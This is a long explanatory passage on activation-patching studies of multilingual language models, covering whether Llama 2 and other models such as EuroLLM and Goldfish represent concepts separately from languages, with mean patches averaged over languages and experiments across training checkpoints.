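1135 1135
hello hello
?
```

The patch replaces the latent at the question mark, and the model should continue with whatever the new latent represents. This prompt contains no French word, so LEMON does not compete with BOOK. If BOOK had been present at layer 13 but outweighed by LEMON, it should have become readable in this prompt.

Dumas and colleagues used 38 German–Italian source prompts and could decode the source concept in Italian from layer 16 onward, about where the last range of the main sweep begins. This agreement makes it more likely that the concept becomes available at the last token at layer 16, and less likely that the onset there only reflects competition between two concepts.

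Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that the layers after the patch can add information, so successful decoding doesn't guarantee that the latent stored everything in the answer. But any information from the source prompt must have come through the latent, because the new run has no other access to that prompt.

Failure to decode a concept is less conclusive, since a repetition prompt may not reveal everything a latent encodes. In tests on four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, this type of prompt recovered a model's eventual prediction better than the logit lens did, but consistently only from layer 10 upward. The layers in question here are within that range, though Llama 2 7B was not among the models tested.

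### The same sweep in other models

Dumas and colleagues repeated the sweep on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and the 80-layer Llama 2 70B. In their 2024 workshop paper, they report that all four behave like Llama 2 7B. But the middle range is less pronounced in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, where LEMON in Italian reaches a lower peak probability.

They take this as a hint that these models process output language and concept in more nearly the same layers. In terms of the sums above, the concept would begin to arrive before the language signal was much past its halfway point, so no single-layer patch could transfer all of one and none of the other. An average can also have a low peak if every word pair has a clear middle range but that range falls at slightly different layers for different pairs.

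Neither explanation implies that these models entangle language and concept. Two kinds of information can arrive at the same time and still occupy separate directions in the latent, but a patch that replaces the whole latent can't separate them in that case.

Variengien and Winsor found that mixed answers in question answering were strong between 40 and 80 percent of a model's depth. The middle range for translation in Llama 2 7B is much narrower, from roughly 40 to 50 percent. In Pythia 2.8B, the source prompt's own answer took over only after layer 27 of 32, compared with layer 16 or 17 here. Both the tasks and the models differ, so it's unclear which explains the gap.

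The replications also used the same languages for all five models. The source prompts were German–Italian and the target prompts French–Chinese, so the patch always replaced Chinese with Italian. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results apply only to the kind of prompts used. If switching into Chinese takes a stronger signal than switching into Italian, for instance, the reverse patch could have a later onset layer.

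### Two hypotheses that fit the results

Dumas and colleagues end the sweep with two hypotheses about how the model translates:

- **H1:** The model represents concept and language independently. It determines the output language from the context, then identifies the concept, and in the last layers turns the two into the first token of a word.
- **H2:** The model always represents a concept together with a language. It determines the output language, then the input language and the concept as expressed in that language, and finally carries out a translation specific to this pair of languages.

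In the middle range, H1 and H2 both predict that the model produces "limone". Under H1, the model combines the general concept LEMON with the Italian instruction. Under H2, it combines a specifically French "citron" with the same instruction and translates it into Italian. Neither prompt contains a French–Italian example, but the model could have learned to translate between these languages in training.

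The other two ranges don't distinguish between the hypotheses either. After an early patch, the target run still computes its usual answer, so both hypotheses predict "柠檬". A late patch transfers an answer that the source run has mostly computed, so both predict "libro".

The sweep does count against a stricter version of H2, in which the instruction at the last token specifies both languages. Under that version, the patch at layer 12 would have inserted an instruction to translate from German into Italian, and the model would have had to apply it to a French word. The patch succeeded, which suggests that the instruction specifies only the output language, or at least that the model can still translate when the instruction specifies the wrong input language. This result is consistent with H2 as Dumas and colleagues state it, because in their version the model identifies the input language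 after the output language. To decide between H1 and H2, they needed another experiment, in which they averaged latents for one concept over several languages.

### Why BOOK never appears in Chinese

The sweep produces three of the four possible combinations of concept and language. The missing one is "书", the source concept in the target prompt's output language. To produce it, a patch would have to bring in BOOK without the Italian instruction. But BOOK reaches the last token only after the Italian instruction does, so every latent there that contains BOOK also contains the instruction. The patch copies both, and the target run doesn't restore the Chinese instruction afterwards.

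Other tasks have the same asymmetry. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day is five days after Thursday. They then replaced the last-token latent at layer 15 with one from another question, such as which day is two days after Monday. In 81 percent of these patches, the model combined the new number with the original day, which in this example gives Saturday. They could not isolate the day in the same way by patching whole latents at the last token. They explain that the number always reaches the last token before the day does, so no layer has a latent there that contains only the day.

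They could still swap the day without the number by replacing only a learned eight-dimensional subspace of the latent. Just before the layer 18 MLP, this worked in more than 95 percent of cases. The day and the number were therefore separable within one latent, even though patching the whole latent could not swap the day alone.

The absence of "书" is therefore not evidence that Llama 2 ties the concept BOOK to Italian. Patching at the word to be translated does produce "书".

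## Patching the word to be translated and averaging it over languages

To obtain "书", the source concept in the target prompt's output language, Dumas and colleagues patched the last token of the word to be translated. In the running example, they replaced the latents at "citron" with those from "Buch". They did not patch the target prompt's last token, so the target run could still assemble the instruction to answer in Chinese. Attention heads then retrieved the concept BOOK from the position of "citron".

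### How the concept patch works

Let *p* be the position of the last token of "Buch" in the source prompt, and *q* the position of the last token of "citron" in the target prompt. A concept patch that starts at layer *j* sets

$$h_q^{(m)}(T) := h_p^{(m)}(S) \quad \text{for } m = j, j+1, \ldots, 31.$$

This patch covers layer *j* and every layer above it, whereas the last-token patches changed one layer at a time. Dumas and colleagues patched multiple layers because the concept seems to enter the last token gradually, from roughly layer 16 to layer 20. The attention heads in each of these layers read the word's latent at that layer, so the latent must encode BOOK at all of them.

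A patch at layer 10 alone would not guarantee this. In the target run, layers 11 and up would still process the position and could restore LEMON from the rest of the word. For instance, if a tokenizer splits "citron" into "cit" and "ron", a patch at "ron" leaves "cit" in place. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) use the same design in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* for a similar reason, because later computation suppresses a patch at a single layer.

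Even the longer patch may not entirely overwrite the information from the target prompt. Körner and colleagues infer this from patching between prompts with the same language pair, which differed only in the concept and the solved examples. After the patch, the model translated the source concept correctly about as often as it did without patching, or less often, particularly in languages with little training data.

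In Llama 2 7B, "书" had a very high probability when the patch started at any layer from 0 to 15. When it started at layer 16 or later, the answer was "柠檬" again. This matches the last-token sweep, in which the source concept began to determine the output at layer 16 or 17. Once attention heads have moved LEMON to the last token, patching at "citron" no longer changes the answer.

With "书", patching has produced all four combinations of concept and output language. The result also shows that the latents at "Buch" do not impose an output language. They come after five German–Italian examples, so they could encode that the answer should be Italian, but if so, that information doesn't override the instruction to answer in Chinese.

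The concept patch can't distinguish H1 (independent concept and language) from H2 (concepts always tied to a language). The model may have taken a general concept BOOK from the patch and expressed it in Chinese. It may equally have taken the German word "Buch" from the patch and used a mechanism for translating German into Chinese. The second explanation is quite natural for a patch from layer 0, which is close to replacing the French word in the prompt with a German one. Dumas and colleagues expected the patch to succeed under both hypotheses, so a failure would have counted against both.

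Single-source patches also work for factual recall. Zhou and colleagues used prompts such as "The capital of France is" and patched the name of the country. Within one model and one language, this raised the probability of the source country's capital in 76 to 98 percent of cases. This criterion is lenient, because any rise counts and a random patch would succeed about half the time.

In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) used Gemma 2 9B to compare Hindi words in their native script with the same words in Latin letters. Patches from the two versions gave nearly identical probabilities for the source concept, with a KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) below 0.01. The same held for averages over several Indian languages. The experiment shows that the concept transfers regardless of script, but it doesn't test the output language, because the source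 and target prompts all asked for Italian.

### What the two hypotheses predict for an average

To separate the hypotheses, Dumas and colleagues needed a patch that should work under H1 and fail under H2. For each concept, they built five source prompts with different language pairs:

| Input language | Output language | Word for BOOK at the patched position |
|---|---|---|
| German | Italian | "Buch" |
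| Dutch | Finnish | "boek" |
| Chinese | Spanish | "书" |
| Spanish | Russian | "libro" |
| Russian | Korean | "книга" |

The target prompt still asked for French into Chinese. At every layer from *j* upward, they averaged the five latents and inserted the result at "citron":

$$h_q^{(m)}(T) := \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} h_{p_i}^{(m)}(S_i)$$

Under H1, each latent is the sum of a concept term and a language term, and the concept term is the same in all five. The average is therefore

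$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_i = z_{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\text{language},\,i}.$$

Averaging leaves the concept term at full strength. It blends the language terms into something that corresponds to no actual language, but this should do little harm because the instruction to answer in Chinese is at the last token. H1 therefore predicts that "书" stays probable.

Under H2, the five latents share no term that averaging would preserve. Their average mixes a German item, a Dutch item and so on, and a mechanism that translates from one particular language couldn't use that mixture. H2 therefore predicts that the probability of "书" drops.

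### Why an average can be better than its parts

An average can even improve on the single latents if each of them represents the concept imperfectly. Suppose that a latent has only three coordinates. The first measures the evidence for BOOK, the second the evidence for MAGAZINE, and the third depends on the language. The model names whichever concept has the larger value. A perfect latent for BOOK would have 2 and 0 in the first two coordinates, but the actual ones contain noise (all numbers are invented):

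| Word | BOOK | MAGAZINE | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buch" | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3 |
| "boek" | 2.6 | −0.4 | 2 |
| "书" | 1.8 | −0.9 | −4 |
| "libro" | 2.9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "книга" | 2.0 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Average | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A patch from "Buch" alone would make the model answer with the Chinese word for "magazine", because 1.4 is greater than 1.2. The average gives BOOK by a wide margin. Its first two coordinates are close to the perfect values, and its language coordinate is nearly zero.

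If the noise in each latent is independent and has standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in an average of *k* latents has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, or $0.45\,\sigma$ for five latents. With $\sigma = 1$ in the example, a single latent would favour MAGAZINE about 8 percent of the time, and an average of five would do so less than 0.1 percent of the time.

Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. German "Schloss", Dutch "slot" and Russian "замок" can each mean either a castle or a lock. These are three of the five input languages, so a mean patch for CASTLE could keep a strong pull toward LOCK. If errors in different languages have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average is

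$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}},$$

which for five languages and $\rho = 0.3$ is $0.66\,\sigma$. Adding more languages then helps less and less, because the shared part of the error never cancels.

### The result and its control

Averaging raised the probability of the correct Chinese word above its level with the single-source patch. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote among languages and take it as evidence for H1. They found the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and the more multilingual Aya 23 8B.

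A latent at "Buch" also depends on the five solved examples before it, so averaging over languages might help only by smoothing out their influence. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged latents for "Buch" over five German–Italian prompts that differed only in their examples. This brought no gain, so the choice of examples had not limited the single-source patch. They suggest that the model maps a word to the right concept more successfully in some languages than in others, so adding languages provides information about the concept that more German prompts do not.

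The control doesn't rule out that one of the five languages accounts for most of the result. Chinese is the obvious candidate, because the word patched from the Chinese–Spanish prompt is already the correct answer. The model might partly copy "书" from the average instead of expressing a general concept in Chinese. Repeating the experiment without the Chinese prompt would test this.

Körner and colleagues selected source pairs more strictly in EuroLLM, leaving out English and both languages of the target prompt. For a target prompt from French into English, this still left 42 source pairs to average over. For most target pairs, the patched model named the source concept at least as accurately as the unpatched model translated it, although part of the gain reflects changes other than better translation. The mean patch can therefore work even when the answer is not among its sources. It worked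 up to about layer 14 of 24, slightly deeper relative to the model's total depth than in Llama 2 7B.

### What averaging can hide

Dumas and colleagues treat the success of the mean patch as evidence that concept and language are independent. The argument below is not theirs, and it leads to a weaker conclusion. It starts from a formula with a third term:

$$z = z_{\text{concept}} + z_{\text{language}} + w$$

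The term *w* depends on the combination of concept and language. For "Buch", it contains whatever the word doesn't share with words for BOOK in general or with German words in general. We can write any set of latents in this form. *w* is zero in the additive picture and large in the entangled one.

The mean patch inserts

$$z_{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\text{language},\,i} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i.$$

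If the five *w* terms point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel in the average, which removes much of the term that distinguishes the two accounts. When the mean patch succeeds, the shared component is enough for the model to name the concept in Chinese, but every ordinary latent may still contain *w*.

The term *w* may even make up most of the latent. Suppose that a model stored BOOK in a different coordinate for each of five languages, with "Buch" as (2, 0, 0, 0, 0), "boek" as (0, 2, 0, 0, 0), and so on. Their average is (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). If later layers recognise BOOK by adding up the five coordinates, they get 2 from each latent and also from the average. The mean patch would then work perfectly, although the average has only 20 percent of the squared length of a single latent. The other 80 percent is specific to one language, and if every concept has its own five coordinates,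 nearly all of it counts as *w*.

The mean patch would fail in this model only if later layers needed a strong value in one coordinate, for example above 1. H2's prediction depends on a similar assumption, that a mechanism for German input cannot work with a German signal diluted by four others. The experiment therefore counts against the combination of entangled latents and such selective mechanisms.

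The gain from averaging is a hint that *w* is not zero. In a purely additive model, all five latents would contain the same concept term, so averaging could help only by weakening the language terms or cancelling noise from the examples. The control makes noise cancellation unlikely. The gain could still come from weaker language terms, from one unusually good source language, or from averaging out errors specific to a word in a language, which are part of *w*.

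A translation model offers a direct estimate of how large such a term can be. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) divides the variance of 13,635 word embeddings from the encoder of NLLB-200, a model that covers 200 languages, into the same three parts:

| | Concept | Language | Combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word on its own | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| Word in the sentence "I saw a … near the river" | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |

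Putting the word into a sentence almost eliminated the language term but left the combination term about the same size. Because each word has only one embedding, the combination term also includes any noise, so about 30 percent is an upper estimate of the true interaction. NLLB-200 has a different architecture from Llama 2, so these shares can't be assumed to hold for Llama 2. They do show that a large shared component and a substantial *w* can coexist.

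In a student project on Llama 3.1 8B, *Decomposing the activations of Large Language Models*, Sándor (2025) averaged last-token latents for each concept over language pairs, and for each output language over concepts. Subtracting one concept's average from a latent and adding another's changed the concept in the answer. Swapping language averages in the same way changed the language, and making both swaps changed both. These additive shifts worked even though an analysis of the vectors, for 123 concepts and 13 languages, found no clear subspaces for concepts or for languages.

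### A shared concept or an English one

The shared component also need not be neutral between languages. Suppose that Llama 2 converted each input language's word for "book" into the English word before translating it into the output language. All five latents would then contain English "book", their average would keep it, and the mean patch would succeed. This could happen even though none of the prompts contains English, because the model would produce the English word itself. The mean patch would also succeed if the model used a concept space that belongs to no language but lies closest to English words, as Wendler and colleagues proposed, so its success doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

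*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) suggests that if the concept space were truly universal, interventions from all languages should work equally well. Körner and colleagues also patched from prompts that merely copy an English word, which partly tests this. With Chinese or Russian as the output language, this English source was no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes worse. In OLMo-2 7B, whose training data was English with only accidental amounts of other languages, the English source was generally stronger.

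Neither comparison is quite fair. The English source was a single latent, while the other source was an average over many pairs, so a tie could mean that English is a better source than any other single language. For OLMo-2, the output language was always English, which favours English sources. A cleaner test would patch from one language at a time and use an output language that is not among the sources.

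Single-source patches do show differences in direction. Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026), in *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on English and one other language. They measured how often a concept patch made the model output the complete correct word, averaged over starting layers 0 to 14:

| Other language | Into English | From English |
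|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 39.8% | 18.6% |
| Hindi | 52.7% | 36.3% |
| Bengali | 37.3% | 5.4% |

The models expressed a transferred concept more often in English than in the other language. This is consistent with a concept space that lies closer to English, but it could also happen because the models are better at producing English words.

The amount of sharing also depended on the training text. When Wang and colleagues placed a translated one-sentence summary before each English document, the rate from Japanese into English rose to 58.8 percent, and rates rose in four of the other five directions. Adding the same summaries as separate documents gave lower rates in all six directions. This suggests that training on related content in both languages within one document strengthens the shared component.

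A representation that several languages share can still reflect which languages the model was trained on. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained only on English with models trained on English and one of eight other languages. Adding a second language shifted the representations of English concepts by more than they differed among English-only models. For instance, the concept WEDDING DRESS shifted along a contrast between red and white.

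However, a resemblance to English does not prove that a model works through English. In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues took latents from an English-only model, applied a rotation they had fitted on translated sentences, and patched the results into separate models for French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. The patch raised the probability of the source country's capital in 66 to 85 percent of cases, so models can arrive at similar arrangements of concepts without any shared training.

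Without the rotation, the success rate fell below 50 percent because the same arrangement had a different orientation in each model. The mean patch is therefore more informative than a comparison of shapes. Dumas and colleagues averaged the latents without rotating them, and the result was usable. The five languages must therefore share directions within Llama 2, at least for the part of the latent that later layers use to name the concept.

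### Writing a definition from an averaged latent

Naming a concept requires only the first token of one word. Dumas and colleagues also tested whether a model can use an averaged latent over many tokens, by having it write a definition. Their prompts list words with short definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and end with a word that still needs one. For BOOK and an English target prompt that asks for a definition of "lemon", the experiment runs as follows:

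1. Run several source prompts that contain a word for BOOK and stop right after it. They are either translation prompts, as before, or definition prompts in other languages.
2. Average the latents at the last token, separately for each layer.
3. Insert the averages at the last token of "lemon", in all layers.
4. Let the model write the definition, and check whether it describes a book.

To score the result, Dumas and colleagues used a multilingual sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. They compared the generated definition with the mean vector of BabelNet's definitions of the concept. Several baselines give the scores a scale:

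- a genuine BabelNet definition, which they left out of the mean when scoring it
- the definition that the model writes when the prompt contains the right word in the right language
- the definition that it writes when the prompt contains the word in a foreign language
- the bare word in place of a definition

They also measured how similar each definition was to the definitions of other concepts.

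In Llama 2 7B, definitions from patched latents scored at least as well as those from ordinary prompting, and latents averaged over several languages did slightly better than latents from a single language. Tests with Aya 23 8B and Gemma 2 2B showed the same trends. A patch could do better than the word itself because a single word can be ambiguous. English "nail" can mean a metal pin or part of a finger, while Spanish uses "clavo" for the pin and "uña" for the part of the finger.

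Source latents from translation prompts and from definition prompts gave similar scores, so the shared component is not specific to translation. This is the most important addition to the earlier result. The similarity score is coarse, though, because a definition that is vague or wrong in a detail can still score as similar to the correct ones. Dumas and colleagues also measured how well the patched model predicted the genuine definitions, but they relied less on this measure because it seemed less fine-grained and more sensitive to syntax.

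Some averages in this experiment used only one input language. For French definitions, the translation prompts all used English input words and differed only in output language. Averaging over them tests whether the latent still works when its context includes different output languages, but not whether words from different languages share a representation. Averaging over the definition prompts for the same French target does test this, because their input words were in Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish.

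All of these experiments use simple concepts, which Dumas and colleagues name as a limitation. They did not study words such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature, which have no ready equivalent in other languages. They add that finer methods will be needed to show how far models adapt a concept to a language. The restriction to simple concepts matters for the argument about *w*, because the experiments include only words that have translations in all the languages involved. Words like "book" and "lemon" may have little meaning that is specific to one language. Language-specific meaning could be most of what "Waldeinsamkeit" expresses, and the word has no set of equivalents to average over.

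## Checking the averaged patch by full words, by hand and during training

Dumas and colleagues judged the mean patch by the first token of the answer and tested only finished models. Körner and colleagues scored complete words, had native speakers sort the errors, and tracked the effect across 26 checkpoints (versions saved during training) of EuroLLM-1.7B. They confirm that the mean patch works but explain part of its advantage differently.

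### Three sources for one concept

Their patches start at layer 10 of 24 and cover every layer above it. In one example, the target prompt asks for French "triomphe" in English, and the source concept is CURTAIN. The patch succeeds if the model answers "curtain". The latents come from one of three sources:

| Source | Prompts for CURTAIN | Prompts averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages | Finnish "verho" into Polish, Polish "zasłona" into Spanish, and so on | 42 |
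| English copying | English "curtain" into English | 1 |
| Same language pair | French "rideau" into English | 1 |

Only the patch from other languages is a mean, taken over 30 to 56 language pairs depending on the target. The solved examples express the same five concepts in every source prompt, so the mean does not average over different example concepts. As a baseline, the model also translates "rideau" into English without a patch.

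The mean patch matched or beat this baseline for most target pairs throughout training. When the output language was English, English copying was the best source at first, and the mean patch did nearly as well.

The same-pair patch never beat the baseline, although it inserts the latents the model forms when it translates "rideau" normally. Körner and colleagues therefore think some information from the target prompt survives the patch.

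TRIUMPH could survive in the tokens after the word, as well as in the earlier tokens of a split word. For instance, the closing quotation mark can pick up information about TRIUMPH in layers 0 to 9, before the patch begins. The wrong answers could also come from a mismatch, since the copied latents come from a prompt with different solved examples. If TRIUMPH survives, many of the wrong answers should be "triumph", whereas a mismatch should produce more varied errors.

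Either way, patching itself makes translation worse, and this presumably lowers the mean patch's results too. Comparing the mean patch with unpatched translation therefore understates what the other languages contribute. The same-pair patch is a better baseline, but it differs from the mean patch in both the number of languages and the choice of languages. Patching from Finnish alone, for example, would separate these two factors.

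### Why the patched model can beat the unpatched one

One reason is that, with the patch, the model doesn't have to understand the input word. A prompt with a mean patch may still ask for a translation from Swahili, which was not in EuroLLM's training data, but the concept comes from languages the model knows. The input language therefore mattered much less with the patch than without it, although results for Swahili into English fluctuated more than others.

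The model still has to produce the output word. For Russian and Chinese, patched accuracy never exceeded that of ordinary translation from English. The mean patch can therefore bring accuracy from a weak input language closer to that from a strong one, but these results are not evidence that it makes the model better at expressing a concept in Russian.

### Sorting the errors by hand

Native speakers of English, Chinese and Russian assigned the patched outputs to categories:

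| Category | Expected word | Answer | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | poverty | poverty | correct |
| Synonym | outlander | foreigner | correct |
| Different grammatical form | actor | actress | partially correct |
| More general term | liquor | drink | partially correct |
| More specific term | insect | honeybee | partially correct |
| Term of the same kind | skirt | dress | partially correct |
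| Untranslated | culture | cultura | partially correct |
| Related concept | archer | arrow | partially correct |
| Unrelated | aunt | sheep | wrong |

The Russian labels cover only 111 of the 256 concepts. All three annotators labelled the same 120 English outputs, and their agreement on these had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Partially correct answers outnumbered wrong ones for every language pair, and the share of wrong answers stayed mostly stable or fell during training. Körner and colleagues conclude that the averaged latents contain some of the meaning before the model can name the exact concept. The model gave broader terms more often than narrower ones. Russian had more errors of grammatical form, probably because its nouns have many forms.

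A total for partially correct answers combines two kinds of failure that have different implications for whether models encode language and concept separately. "Cultura" expresses the right concept in the wrong language, so the concept transferred but the instruction to answer in English failed. "Dress" for "skirt" is in the right language but names a related concept instead.

### Different senses and look-alike words

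The main correction to earlier work comes from comparing patched and unpatched answers for individual words. Without a patch, the model sometimes translated French "avocat" as "avocado", although the answer in the word list was "attorney". It also copied French words that look like English ones, answering "tour" instead of "tower", "coin" instead of "corner", and "course" instead of "racing".

With the mean patch, the model answered "attorney" and "tower". Its translation of Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow", and both are valid. Körner and colleagues therefore attribute some of the apparent gains to changes in behaviour rather than to better translation. They give examples of these changes but don't estimate how much of the gain the changes explain.

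The design makes such changes likely. When the source concept is TOWER, the patched run doesn't contain the French word "tour", so the model can't copy it. The target prompt asks for some other word, and the latents come from words such as Spanish "torre" and Finnish "torni". Similarly, the source words for ATTORNEY include Spanish "abogado", which doesn't also mean "avocado". The patched model has a clearer input than the unpatched model, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it translates the same input better.

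This weakens the claim that averaging improves the model's representation of a concept. It is less clear how far this applies to the original experiment, because Dumas and colleagues compared the mean patch with a patch from German alone, not with unpatched translation. Ambiguous German words could have made the German patch perform worse. Copying look-alike words is unlikely to explain their result, since German words don't resemble their Chinese translations.

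The case for a shared concept code is weakened less. If the languages share such a code, averaging should change "avocado" to "attorney", because it preserves what the languages share and dilutes a sense that only the French word has. The answer "tower" also supports a shared code, because the model can't get it by copying "torre" or "torni".

But neither change requires an average. A single unambiguous word such as "abogado" might also produce "attorney", and a model that first translates everything into English would give the same answers. The examples also show that latents are not purely additive in concept and language. The second sense of "avocat" is specific to that French word, not to ATTORNEY or to French in general, so it falls under *w*, the term for the combination of concept and language.

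The averaged patch also works less well for rare words. The patched model usually translated frequent words correctly from early in training, but it almost never got some rare ones right. With French or Spanish as the input language, it made more errors on the rarest concepts than the unpatched model did. For such words, the representation from one well-trained language can evidently be more useful than an average over several.

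### When the shared representation appears

Körner and colleagues wanted to know whether a model first learns a separate set of concepts for each language and merges them later. If so, the mean patch should fail early in training, even for words the model can already translate.

They found no such delay. The mean patch kept pace with unpatched translation from early in training. The first checkpoint comes after about 48 billion of EuroLLM's 4 trillion training tokens. The English copying source and the mean patch also developed similarly, which suggests that usable English concepts didn't appear much earlier than shared ones.

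The evidence for the beginning of training is weak, though. Many outputs at the first two checkpoints were gibberish, and the model tended to copy words before it learned to translate them. Both accuracies were low at that stage, so the fact that they were equal is not very informative. The results do support the claim that the shared representation develops together with the ability to translate, not long after it.

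The gain from patching was largest for English output, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian. This order matches the languages' shares of the training data in the first phase, which were half for English, 3 to 4 percent for Chinese and 2 to 3 percent for Russian. But three languages are too few to separate the effect of data share from other factors, such as Russian's many word forms.

Körner and colleagues repeated the experiment with English as the output language in two larger models. Apertus 8B, whose training data covers 1,811 languages, already responded well to the mean patch at its first available checkpoint and improved little afterwards. That checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens of training, so the shared representation could have developed earlier.

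OLMo-2 7B, the largely English model, has a checkpoint after about 1 billion tokens. Its accuracy under the mean patch rose during training. Körner and colleagues suggest that the model aligned other languages gradually, as stray text in them appeared in its training data. Results from the three models support the view that multilingual data speeds up sharing, although the models also differ in size and architecture.

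### Does parallel text create the shared representation?

EuroLLM's training data changed for the last 10 percent of training. Until then, the parallel data (texts paired with their translations) mostly linked other languages to English, but afterwards it also linked them to one another. Unpatched translation improved, particularly for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Under the mean patch, exact matches increased while synonyms stayed level, so the model more often produced the expected word from the list.

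Körner and colleagues credit the multi-way parallel data, but the data mix also changed in other ways at the same time. High-quality text such as Wikipedia and books rose from 9 to 34.4 percent of the data, web text fell from 77 to 46.6 percent, and the share of English fell from 50 to 32.5 percent. Any of these changes could have helped the smaller languages.

A controlled experiment found that ordinary parallel data had little effect. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four English–Finnish models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. Parallel sentences made up 0, 1, 2 or 5 percent of the data. A measure of correlation between the latents of translated sentences began to rise within the first 5,000 of about 95,000 training steps and peaked at about 0.7 in all four models.

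Parallel data may have sped up the early phase. Leino and Tiedemann added a "Finnish" vector to the latents to make the models continue English stories in Finnish. During the first 20,000 training steps, the continuations from the model with 5 percent parallel data came closest in coherence to that model's ordinary Finnish output. The finished models showed no such difference. Because the experiment used only two languages, it can't test whether linking many languages directly is better than linking each one to English.

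The summary experiment by Wang and colleagues is closer to a test of pairing itself, because the two models with summaries differed only in the placement of the summaries. Pairing the summaries with their documents raised the success rate of concept patches by 6.7 to 22.3 percentage points, depending on the direction.

These results are compatible. Leino and Tiedemann mostly measured how similar the latents are, while Wang and colleagues measured whether the model can name a transferred concept. Wang and colleagues also paired every English document with a summary, whereas parallel text never exceeded 5 percent in the Finnish experiment. Pairing may therefore make a shared representation easier to use without being necessary for it to form. Both studies trained only one model per condition, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the effects.

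### Patching between models that never trained together

If sharing doesn't depend on parallel text, it may not depend on joint training either. Zhou and colleagues tested this with Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on a single language. The models they patched have 125 million parameters and 12 layers, and share neither training text nor vocabulary. In the main training corpora for languages other than English, at most 0.1 percent of sampled lines were in English.

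To fit the rotation between two such models, Zhou and colleagues ran translated sentences through both and stored the latents as the rows of two matrices, *X* for the source language and *Y* for the target language. For each layer, they then found the matrix *W* that best maps one onto the other:

$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \lVert XW - Y \rVert_F^2$$

The condition $W^\top W = I$ allows *W* to rotate or mirror the space but not to stretch it, so all distances and angles stay the same. They fitted *W* on roughly 5,000 sentence pairs per language pair, holding out a fifth for testing. Then they applied it, without refitting, to single words in a different task:

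1. Run the English model on "The capital of France is" and store the latents at "France".
2. Multiply each latent by the *W* for its layer.
3. Run the German model on the same question about another country, and insert the results at the country's name from a chosen layer upward.
4. Check whether the probability of "Paris" rises.

With 30 countries, there are 870 such combinations per language. The success rates of 66 to 85 percent across five target languages are somewhat flattering, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best starting layer for each language. For German, the rate was 85 percent with the chosen layer but 79.7 percent with a fixed start at layer 2. They used that fixed start to test seven types of fact between English and German:

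| Fact | Combinations | Patch within the German model | Rotated English patch | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | 870 | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
| City → country | 870 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| Landmark → city | 450 | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |
| Country → continent | 398 | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Work → author | 132 | 54.5% | 47.0% | 17.4% |
| Work → composer | 56 | 75.0% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
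| Invention → inventor | 56 | 55.4% | 69.6% | 39.3% |

The random patch had the same mean and covariance as real latents from the English model. Its success rate ranged from 5.3 to 64.3 percent, so 50 percent is not a reliable chance level. The rotated patch did better than the random one for every type of fact, and the confidence intervals overlapped only for composers.

Any rise in the probability of "Paris" counts as a success, even if "Paris" doesn't gain on the original answer. Zhou and colleagues saw this problem with an affine map, which can stretch the space. The map raised the probabilities of both capitals, and often raised the original one more. They excluded it for this reason, but the success rates for the rotation use the same lenient score.

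*Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* (2026) also patches between Goldfish models, but without a fitted map. It reports that the patches steer predictions in semantically consistent directions, most strongly in early and middle layers. This result is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' unrotated control, which fell below 50 percent.

Their sentence comparisons also suggest that the two models' raw coordinates have little in common. At the final layer, the nearest latent in the other model belonged to the correct translation in 88.7 percent of cases with the rotation and in 0.2 percent without it. With the 1,173 test sentences for English and French, guessing would give about 0.1 percent. These figures are for whole sentences at the last layer, so the coordinates could still overlap somewhat for single words in earlier layers. Testing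 both methods on the same facts, with the same score and a random control, would answer the question.

Even with a rotation, the match is far from complete. At layer 8, the difference between rotated and actual sentence latents was 79 to 93 percent as large as the actual latents, for English paired with four other languages. Much of this difference lay in directions where the target model's latents vary little, which may be why the patches still worked. *Double Trouble* cautions that aligning common words doesn't show that other concepts keep the same relationships. In its comparisons, models still represented concepts left out of the fitting differently.

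These experiments change the explanation for why a multilingual model shares concepts across languages more than the evidence that it does. Concepts may be arranged similarly across languages even without joint training, but joint training seems to give them the common orientation that lets a mean patch work without rotation.

If each language instead had its own unrelated orientation inside EuroLLM, the average over seven source languages would have a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{7}$, or about 0.38, with the latent from any one of them. Later layers might still recover the concept from such a mixture, but they would need to decode all seven versions at once, so a common orientation is the simpler explanation.

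## Adding control patches to separate language from content

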